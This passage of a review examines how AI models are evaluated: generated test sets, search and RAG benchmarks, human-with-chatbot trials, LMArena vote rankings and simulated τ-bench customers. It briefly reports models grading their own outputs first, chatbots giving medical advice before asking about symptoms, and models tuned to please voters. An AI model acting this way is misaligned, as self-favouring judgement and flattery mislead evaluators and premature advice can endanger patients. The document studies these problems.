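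Neither coefficient measures how serious a ranking mistake is. A company that bought the winner of test Y would get the second-best assistant. If test Y had swapped D and E instead, $\tau$ would still be 0.8, but the company would get the best assistant. The coefficients also don't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which matters when the better system is slower or more expensive.

### Search engines

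The best evidence for generated tests comes from search. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues had GPT-4 and a smaller model read passages and write queries that each passage would answer. Professional assessors removed queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant documents, which left 31 of the 97 queries. The 31 systems entered in a 2023 search competition then ran these queries and 51 real ones, and the assessors judged the results.

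The systems ranked similarly on the two sets of queries ($\tau = 0.815$), with about 43 of the 465 pairs of systems in a different order. All types of system scored higher on the generated queries, so the results resemble the pattern of test X.

Agreement depended on how the researchers decided which documents were relevant. When they counted only the passage behind each query as relevant, $\tau$ fell to 0.157. When GPT-4 replaced the human assessors, $\tau$ was 0.857, even though GPT-4 and the assessors often disagreed about individual documents. Those disagreements probably average out over thousands of judgements.

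Human assessors threw out two thirds of the generated queries, so the result doesn't show that unfiltered queries would do as well. The systems also ranged from traditional keyword search to combinations of language models, and very different systems are easier for any test to rank correctly. On the other hand, two samples of real queries wouldn't rank 31 systems identically either. Rahmani and colleagues didn't measure how much two such samples would disagree, so some of the disagreement they found may have nothing to do with who wrote the queries.

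Other high correlations from search research are less relevant because they are mainly evidence about machine-made relevance judgements, not machine-made queries. *STCALIR* reports $\tau$ between 0.818 and 0.891 for 11 systems, and *SynDL* (2024) reports 0.857 and 0.829.

### Assistants that answer from documents

Many company chatbots use a retriever to find relevant passages and a language model to write an answer from them. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) checked whether generated questions rank such systems in the same order as human questions do. Two of their four sets of human questions came from real queries to assistants at the software company Pegasystems.

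The generated questions worked fairly well for comparing retriever settings. Averaged over the four datasets, $\tau$ was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and 0.67 with a measure of similarity in meaning. But this comparison was easy because the four settings differed mainly in how much text the retriever passed on, and more text usually gave better answers on both kinds of question.

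Generated questions were less reliable for choosing the language model. With the retriever fixed, the rankings of four or five models differed substantially between generated and human questions, and some correlations were negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the two sets of questions posed different tasks, and that the style of the generated ones may have favoured certain models. With so few models, one or two swaps in rank can change $\tau$ a great deal, so the negative values suggest a problem but don't reliably measure its size.

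They also found a plausible reason why generated questions are easier. GPT-4o wrote each question from a single document, and the top search result was often enough to answer it. For most of the human questions, one result often wasn't enough.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) describe a case where the size of the gap between systems mattered more than their order. They tested retrievers for MiNIonek, a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. For comparison, 89 students listed questions they had recently needed answered, which gave 322 real queries.

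Students' queries averaged 6.8 words, compared with 15.7 for the generated questions. Students wrote things like "Timetable?", while a generated question might be "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" The students' queries also drew on fewer sources (53, compared with 165), and a quarter of those that a page could answer needed the academic calendar.

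The table shows how often the right source was among a retriever's top five results. The "dense" retrievers match queries to documents by meaning, and the "hybrid" one also matches keywords. The retrievers run on two databases, ChromaDB and Qdrant.

| Retriever | Generated questions | Real queries | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, dense | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, dense | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
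| Qdrant, hybrid | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

All three did much worse on real queries, by 29 to 37 percentage points. The hybrid retriever leads on generated questions, but it is effectively tied with the dense Qdrant retriever on real ones. Qdrant's lead there is about three queries out of 165, and the hybrid retriever is ahead by one query if only the top result counts. Kucia and Gawlik's conclusion that the ranking "inverts" is therefore too strong.

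The hybrid retriever's lead disappeared on students' questions. A developer who tuned the system on generated questions would have picked a retriever eight times slower than the fastest one, with no measurable benefit to students. Keyword matching probably helped with the generated questions because they were long and shared many words with the right document. A question like "Timetable?" has only one word to match.

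Short queries were sometimes easier, though. On class schedules, the students' most common topic, the retrievers did better on real queries than on generated ones, because a broad keyword easily matches the main schedule page.

The students were answering a survey, which may have made their queries even shorter than those they would type to a chatbot. The retrieval scores also leave out 157 of the 322 real queries (49%), which no single page in the collection could answer. Some needed live or personal information, and others were too ambiguous. A good assistant would have to refuse or ask for details, but the generated questions can't test this because they all have answers in the documents.

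Even the 165 remaining queries are a weak test of retrieval. A program that ignored the query and always returned the five most requested pages would also score 54.5%. The program has an unfair advantage, since those pages are picked using the test itself, but its score shows how repetitive students' questions are.

### Emotional support

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for conversations with people in distress. In its main test, GPT-5.5 generates the user's messages for three turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the assistant's behaviour out of 10. As a check, the researchers took 30 conversations from ESConv, the human support chats that Gong and colleagues used as a reference. Five models each took the supporter's place, with the help-seeker's messages unchanged. Three of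 the five also had scores on the generated test.

| Model | Generated test | ESConv conversations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.06 | 8.29 | −0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8.82 | 7.29 | −1.53 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 8.34 | 7.83 | −0.51 |

The models scored 0.94 points lower on ESConv on average. Claude Opus 4.7 came first on both tests and the other two models swapped places, which gives $\rho = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.33$. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that rankings on generated tests partly predict rankings on natural conversations.

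Three models are too few to support that claim. Three of the six possible orderings give a $\rho$ of 0.5 or more, so a random ranking would do at least this well half the time. Even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six. Huang and colleagues plan to add the two missing models, which would help, because a perfect match among five would happen by chance only one time in 120.

The last column shows that GPT-5.4 Pro lost three times as many points as Qwen, so the generated test didn't just add a fixed amount to every score. But with 30 conversations and no margins of error for these averages, it's hard to know how much of that difference would appear again if the test were repeated.

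The lower scores don't prove that real people are harder to support, either. The help-seekers in ESConv were replying to a human supporter. If the supporter suggested taking a walk and the help-seeker answered "I tried that", the answer makes no sense when the model has suggested calling a friend instead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which may have lowered the scores by itself. ESConv is also crowdsourced, as *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) notes, so it isn't a record of people turning to an AI for help.

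*EIBench* (2026), which also tests how models handle users' emotions, reports closer agreement between rankings from two simulated users and the choices of people who talked to the models ($\rho$ of 0.82 and 0.70).

### Whether models do better on tests they wrote

A generated test is especially likely to rank systems incorrectly if it favours the model that wrote it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) looked for this bias in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language for all three to translate. When each model also graded the translations, it ranked itself first.

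To separate the effect of writing a test from the effect of grading it, Xu and colleagues had an independent program score the translations instead. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests, averaged over translations into English from four languages, including Bemba and Aymara.

| Model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
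|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Each model gained a small advantage when it wrote the test and a larger one when it also graded it. This is probably because the models write these languages badly and each repeats its own patterns. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive, and models translated their own faulty texts better than their competitors did. Choosing more varied texts reduced the advantage.

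The problem is much smaller in languages the models know well. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with general chat prompts in English and Korean. Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, even when they did the grading, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high. The bias was also low when these strong models ranked much weaker ones. It is therefore most worrying in comparisons between leading models, where a small advantage can decide the order.

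For tests with answer keys, wrong answers matter more than wording. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write maths and language-understanding tests. They divided each model's score on a test by the seven models' average to correct for differences in difficulty. A model's relative score was 0.103 higher on its own maths test than on a human-written one, and 0.058 higher in language understanding.

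They then changed one part of the test at a time. Rewriting human questions in a model's own style accounted for 9% to 15% of the combined effect, and the model's choice of questions for another 11% to 18%. The remaining 67% to 80% came from answer keys. A model that puts a wrong answer in the key will give the same answer on the test, where it is marked correct. Having several models check one another's keys, along with other corrections, raised the correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

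Templates have one advantage over freely generated tests. BOULDER and similar benchmarks calculate the right answer from a database, so they avoid the largest source of bias that Yuan and colleagues found, whichever model paraphrased the questions.

The evidence from search is less clear. Rahmani and colleagues saw little or no bias towards systems built on the model that wrote the queries. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* re-examined the same competition but concluded that GPT-based systems benefit when GPT-4 writes the queries or judges the results. Its statistical model shows a small preference for GPT-based systems when GPT-4 is the judge, but only on one of two measures. The statistical model has no term for whether GPT-written queries help GPT-based systems in particular, so the evidence for that comes from reading scatter plots, based on 18 queries, by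 eye. In both studies, the effect on absolute scores is more serious than the effect on rankings.

### Quality checks that ignore realism

Comparing rankings requires a trusted human test and a set of systems to run on both that test and the generated one. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, propose a cheaper check that needs neither, using LLM judges to examine the tasks in customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench.

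The judges give two scores from 1 to 10, one for whether the expected behaviour fits the customer's request and one for whether it follows company policy. They also list the policy rules that each customer's request would break, such as a rule against changing the number of passengers on a booking. From these lists, the researchers calculate the average number of violations per task and the share of rules that at least three tasks violate.

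Bad tests do get lower scores. Scores fell when Koren and colleagues swapped expected behaviours between tasks, and benchmarks written by stronger models generally scored higher than those written by weaker ones. The judges' ratings also agreed moderately well with one person's ratings of 50 tasks.

But a test can pass these checks without resembling real use. The instructions for the two 1-to-10 scores tell the judge not to consider realism, so a benchmark in which every customer writes perfect paragraphs could get full marks for consistency. The measures of rule-breaking could reward unrealistic tests. A benchmark scores higher on them if each customer tries to break two rules, but many real customers want something the company allows.

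τ³-bench, the latest version of τ-bench, illustrates the difference. Its 50 human-written airline tasks scored about as low on consistency as benchmarks generated by Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They contained 0.4 to 0.6 violations per task, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 for the best generated benchmarks. Part of the low score comes from format, since τ³-bench usually states only the correct outcome, while the generated benchmarks describe every step. These results don't show which benchmark would rank assistants as real customers would.

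Koren and colleagues generated their test benchmarks with IntellAgent. Its developers had validated the system by comparing assistants' performance on its tasks with their performance on τ-bench. But τ-bench also uses a simulated customer, so the two sets of results could match without reflecting how assistants perform with real customers.

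## Trials and public votes with live users

The most direct way to check a benchmark score is to give people the same questions, let them use the model, and see how many they get right. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did this with 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning. The questions cover maths at three levels, physics and moral judgement.

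The study recruited 650 people in the US through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with the help of a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Some had to attempt each of the nine before opening the chat, while others could use it immediately. The chatbot and the procedure were both assigned at random. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

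Chang and colleagues also ran each model alone, 50 times per question. GPT-4o got 49% of the high-school maths questions right when it could reply only with the letter of its chosen option, as on many leaderboards, but 85% when it could reply at any length. The free-text scores are the fairer comparison because chatbot users see full replies. They still differed from people's results by 10 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the letter-only scores.

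The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with free-text scores for the models and results for people who could use the chatbot immediately.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school maths | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
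| Moral scenarios | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. When people worked with the models, the lead shrank to 9 points, or 5 if the people had attempted the question first. A company choosing between the two might well decide that a 5-point lead isn't worth the cost of the bigger model.

### How people narrow the gap

People made GPT-4o's results worse in four of the five subjects and improved Llama's in three. The improvement was clearest in moral scenarios. Llama alone got 49% of them right, the people assigned to it had got 79% right without help, and together they got 72%. Participants must have overruled many of Llama's mistakes, though they might have done just as well without it.

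A simplified formula shows why this narrows the gap. Suppose people submit the model's benchmark answer on a share $c$ of questions and rely on themselves for the rest. If the model's accuracy alone is $m$ and theirs is $h$, their accuracy together is

$$c\,m + (1-c)\,h.$$

For two models used by equally able people, $h$ cancels out and the gap becomes $c(m_1 - m_2)$. Chang and colleagues found that only 34% of conversations followed the benchmark pattern, in which the person nearly repeats the question, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. Setting $c = 0.34$ turns a 25-point gap into 8.5 points. The actual gap was 9 points, but the close match is partly luck, since the model also influenced many of the other conversations.

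Results for individual questions varied much more than the averages. People using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With Llama, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%. These percentages include even tiny differences, and some questions had only five answers from people. If GPT-4o alone always gets a question right, one participant's mistake makes the question count as "worse", and it can never count as "better". The correlation between the model's accuracy and people's accuracy across questions is more informative. It was about 0.45, whereas sampling noise alone would have left it at 0.88 or higher.

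To find out what went wrong, Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o, working alone, had answered correctly all 50 times. In these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer 36% of the time, no clear answer 43% of the time, and a wrong answer 21% of the time. So most of these failures didn't come from people rejecting a right answer. Chang and colleagues mostly blame the way people asked, since many left out details or asked a related but different question. In 69% of these conversations, the opening message wasn't a near-exact rephrasing of the question, but this may be weak evidence for their explanation, because the same may be true of up to 66% of all conversations, including the successful ones.

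People also sometimes reached the correct answer on questions that the models almost never got right alone, and in nearly half of those cases the model had supplied that answer during the chat.

Chang and colleagues prevented participants from copying and pasting the question because someone with a question of their own usually has no text to paste. That's reasonable for most uses of a chatbot, but a student with a homework sheet does have text to paste and would probably get results closer to the model's free-text score.

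In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The disagreement seems to come from the scoring. They used accuracies of 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone, which match the average letter-only scores across the 396 questions. The free-text scores average about 87% and 64%. A model that can reply only with a letter can't work through a maths problem in its reply, so it's much easier to beat.

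Their findings about the participants don't depend on this. They estimated each person's ability to answer questions alone and with a chatbot, and the two abilities had a correlation of only 0.34. The correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability is easier to measure. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the chatbot had, and what it still needed, did better with it but no better alone. Two live trials of the same model could therefore disagree because they recruited different people.

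Chang and colleagues hoped to replace some of this expensive human testing with a trained user model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the conversations about 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Compared with a simulated user that was only prompted, the trained one raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the assistant, and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama. But Llama's free-text score, which involves no user, had a correlation of 0.61 with human accuracy, so the prompted user did worse than this baseline and the trained one only slightly better.

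People can contribute more when they have another source of information. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of over 400 pages. Participants had the manual and an assistant that could search it, which ran on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. At every model size, participants did better than the assistant did when it was given each question once. This isn't very surprising, because the assistant retrieves only five of 2,497 passages for each query, while a person can search again or turn the pages to answer a question such as how many grades of aeroplane fuel the manual mentions.

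Participants were about equally satisfied with all three model sizes. Each person used only one, so they couldn't compare them. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using satisfaction ratings to choose a model.

### Medical advice

Involving people made a far bigger difference in a randomised trial of medical advice by Bean and colleagues, a 2025 preprint later published in *Nature Medicine* and separate from the review of 445 benchmarks. According to the summary in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), language models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of the trial's scenarios. When 1,298 members of the public used the same models, they identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

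That is a drop of at least 60 points, compared with about 10 for GPT-4o in ChatBench. One likely reason for the larger drop is that patients have to decide which symptoms to mention, while the relevant numbers are already given in a maths problem. ChatBench's questions are also multiple choice, so people can still guess the right answer after a confusing conversation. The models' scores on their own did not predict how well the public would do with them.

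Hua and colleagues suspect that much of the trouble begins in the opening exchange, before anyone has described the problem in a way a doctor could use. In July 2026 they tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases written by physicians. One patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication.

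In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. When instructed to ask questions first, the models stopped giving early advice, but only one asked about illness or medication in its first reply. The models did better once a patient proposed something dangerous, such as going to sleep. Without the instruction, they corrected 8 of 9 such plans.

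The patients in this experiment were fixed scripts or, in some runs, a simulated user, so it isn't a repeat of the trial with newer models. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model and condition. The scripts reveal the crucial facts on schedule, whatever the model asks, whereas a real patient might read the advice about bland food and close the chat. The experiment is useful because it identifies a specific way information can go missing, but it can't show how often people would end up with the wrong diagnosis.

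Other studies involved people with health concerns of their own. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians found the agents' conversations more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about equally safe, and people who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 of 114 primary care patients completed a conversation with a diagnostic chatbot. They tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients.

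These studies are more realistic than a trial with assigned scenarios, but they measure whether people feel prepared for an appointment rather than whether they know what is wrong. The results therefore can't show whether the 60-point gap has narrowed.

Assigned tasks, by contrast, have known correct answers, but the participants didn't choose them. Someone working for a 10-cent bonus may give up sooner than someone worried about a chest pain. Participants also never have to work out what to ask about, because the task tells them.

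### How votes become a ranking

Public voting sites let people bring their own tasks and use votes instead of an answer key. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Hiding the models' names keeps visitors from simply voting for a company they like.

The site doesn't rank models by their share of wins, because a model could do well by meeting weak opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ such that

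$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Suppose A beats B in two thirds of their votes, and B beats C equally often. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results and predict that A will beat C 80% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. With thousands of votes, no set of strengths fits perfectly, so a program finds the set that fits best. The site then converts the strengths to points. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead about 51%.

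The rating measures which replies visitors prefer. That works well for a poem or a joke, since visitors are the best judges of whether they enjoyed it. It's less reliable for facts, because people often ask about things they don't know and can't check. Someone who suspects food poisoning might prefer a confident reply about toast and rice to one that only asks questions, even though the questions could save their life. Visitors probably vote for pleasing answers over correct ones in some cases like this, but measuring how often would require an answer key.

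The prompts are real, but they are an odd mix. The site rejects prompts over 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

### The dispute over LMArena

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million votes on 243 models and concluded that LMArena's rules favour a few large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena, which also has a stake, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

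The main complaint is about private testing. Companies can enter unreleased versions of a model under false names, then publish only the one they like best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, their scores would have differed by chance, and the highest would probably have been too high. In symbols, if $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimated strength of version $k$, then

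$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k].$$

Nobody disputes the mathematics, but estimates of the effect's size differ. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It put the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain fades as new votes arrive.

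Singh and colleagues also tested this on the site by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena objected that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. That's true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, and even their margins overlap slightly.

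The two sides are partly describing different effects. As LMArena argues, a lead due to luck fades as new votes come in. But the versions may also differ in ways that visitors care about, and a company that tests 27 of them can find the one visitors like most, an advantage that doesn't fade. LMArena considers this good because it helps companies identify their best model, but visitors' tastes may not be a reliable guide to quality, and the winning version may just be better at pleasing them.

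Access to the site's data raises the same issue. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test how much the data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model. The version trained with no data from the site won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a test assembled from the site's prompts, while the version trained with 70% such data won 49.9%. The 70% version scored slightly lower on MMLU, at 65.9% compared with 66.5% for the version with none.

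LMArena objected that an LLM judge grades Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't measure success with human voters. That is a fair criticism of the headline figure, a 112% relative improvement, but the experiment still shows that a model can get much better at the kind of prompt the site attracts without getting better at everything else.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped receiving votes, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on older prompts, while the mix of prompts keeps changing. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking. The researchers also invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how serious it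 is on the real site.

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that any company may test as many versions as the system can handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to treat the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but companies would still benefit from having more versions to choose from.

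### Votes inside a code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers as they worked, whereas visitors to a voting site have usually stopped what they were doing to go there. Its free add-on for the code editor VS Code shows two suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other. The programmer accepts one with a keystroke, which counts as a vote, or ignores both and keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

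The resulting order had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general one. For three standard coding benchmarks, the correlation was between −0.15 and 0.10, so they did little to predict which models these programmers would prefer. With at most ten models to compare, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and several of the models were nearly tied. These results are therefore only suggestive evidence that public votes predict programmers' choices better than benchmarks do.

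Chi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the tasks. Standard benchmarks rely heavily on short puzzles like those in programming contests and job interviews, but these made up only 18% of their users' tasks. Many of the other tasks involved building websites or the software behind them. Of the 90 win rates between pairs of models, 28 differed substantially between that sort of work and puzzles, while only six did between Python and other programming languages. If this is right, translating a benchmark into more programming languages will not make it much more realistic.

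The setting isn't entirely natural either. Ordinary coding assistants show one suggestion as soon as it's ready. Copilot Arena shows two suggestions together, once both are ready, so that the slower model doesn't lose votes for being slow. But this leaves speed, which matters to programmers, out of the ranking. The ranking also leaves out how often a model's suggestions are useless, because a programmer who ignores both casts no vote. Many chat models couldn't fill gaps in existing code until Chi and colleagues changed how the add-on prompted them. This change raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on a separate test from 7.4% to 49%, so a model's rank may depend partly on how well the workaround suits it.

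A vote here still means more than one on a website, since the programmer has to work with the chosen code. But the median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, which is long enough to read a few lines but not to find out whether they work. Chi and colleagues suggest also measuring how much of the accepted code survives later editing. That would compare the programmer's first impression with what they kept, on a task they chose, without requiring an answer key.

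## Simulated users compared with real people

Researchers can check a test that uses a simulated user by giving the simulated user's instructions to real people and changing nothing else. Two groups did this in 2026 with τ-bench, the customer service test.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced the test, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task begins with written instructions for the customer. In one, the customer has just placed an order for more than $1,160 but has only $1,131 left on the card. The customer asks to split the payment between two cards. If the shop can't do that, the customer wants to cancel the most expensive item, or failing that, to switch every item to its cheapest version, and as a last resort to cancel the whole order.

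The simulated user writes the customer's messages from these instructions, which the agent doesn't see. The agent has the shop's policies and tools for searching and changing the shop's database. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database exactly matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer was supposed to find out. The agent either passes or fails.

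The score therefore depends on the simulated customer as well as the agent. If the customer leaves out one of its fallback options, the database ends up wrong and the agent fails the task. If it explains all of them clearly in its first message, the task is easier than it would be with most people.

### 451 people in the simulator's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026) reports a study in which 451 US adults played the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people attempted each task, producing 495 conversations with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Participants read the instructions beside the chat window, typed their own messages, and filled in a survey about the agent afterwards. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

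They summarised how closely each model resembled the participants in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})}{6}$$

The four $D$ scores cover communication style, how much information customers give and when, how they seek or express clarity, and how they react to errors. Each one averages several simple measurements, such as the percentage of messages with a polite phrase. For a measurement that comes to $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

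$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's had three words or fewer, which gives 2 ÷ 30, or a score of about 7. Polite phrases appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of about 48.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and its success rate with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the gap at each level, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

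| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Survey | ECE (lower is better) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
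| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 models, at 76.0, well below the 92.7 that separate groups of people scored when compared with one another. Style was its weakest area. Newer and more capable models didn't reliably do better. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and the later Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came 28th of the 31 simulators on the index, but its calibration error of 0.081 was the same as that between groups of people. A developer who looked only at success rates would have considered it the best of the 31. This is an example of the problem Liu and colleagues warned about, in which a simulator gets roughly the right results without behaving like a person.

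Two tasks illustrate what the style scores measure. When the agent asked a customer returning an air purifier for identification, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the participant took eight. In the other task, the agent found the wrong flight booking. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to go ahead and add some bags. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the differences, so they aren't necessarily typical.

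### Whether simulated customers are easier to serve

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, completing up to 77.8%. The researchers describe this as an "easy mode" that leads benchmarks to overstate how well agents perform.

The 14-point difference is the largest found, not a typical one. Some of the calibration error comes from chance, since it was 0.081 even when one group of people was compared with another. GPT-4o's 0.096 is quite good by that standard. But calibration error doesn't show the direction of each gap, and most general-purpose simulators erred in the agent's favour, which chance alone wouldn't explain.

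The researchers may also have made the human customers look easier to serve than they are. They used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant made a reasonable effort to play the role and answered the survey thoughtfully. This is a sensible way to remove spam, but it probably also removed some confused or half-hearted customers, the kind that simulators imitate worst.

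τ-bench's definition of success is open to question as well. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. They also thought it had failed, or only partly succeeded, in 33% of those that the program marked as successes. Neither verdict is fully reliable. A customer can't see the database and may not notice that the agent ordered the wrong item, while the program accepts only one final state even if the customer would have been happy with another.

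To make the simulator act more like a person, the researchers told GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and messages containing a long dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The share of messages with emotional language, which had matched people's at 1.3%, fell to 0.7% despite the request for frustration.

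The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Nearly all of the drop came from reactions to errors, which fell from 73.6 to 50.1, and from calibration error, which rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The reactions score probably exaggerates the damage because it depends on rare words. A drop in emotional language from 1.3% to 0.7% of messages was enough to cut that measurement's score from 100 to 70. The score also counts such words anywhere in the conversation, not just after the agent makes a mistake. The calibration result is more worrying because the prompt designed to make the customer realistic made the agent's results less realistic.

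### Customers in four countries

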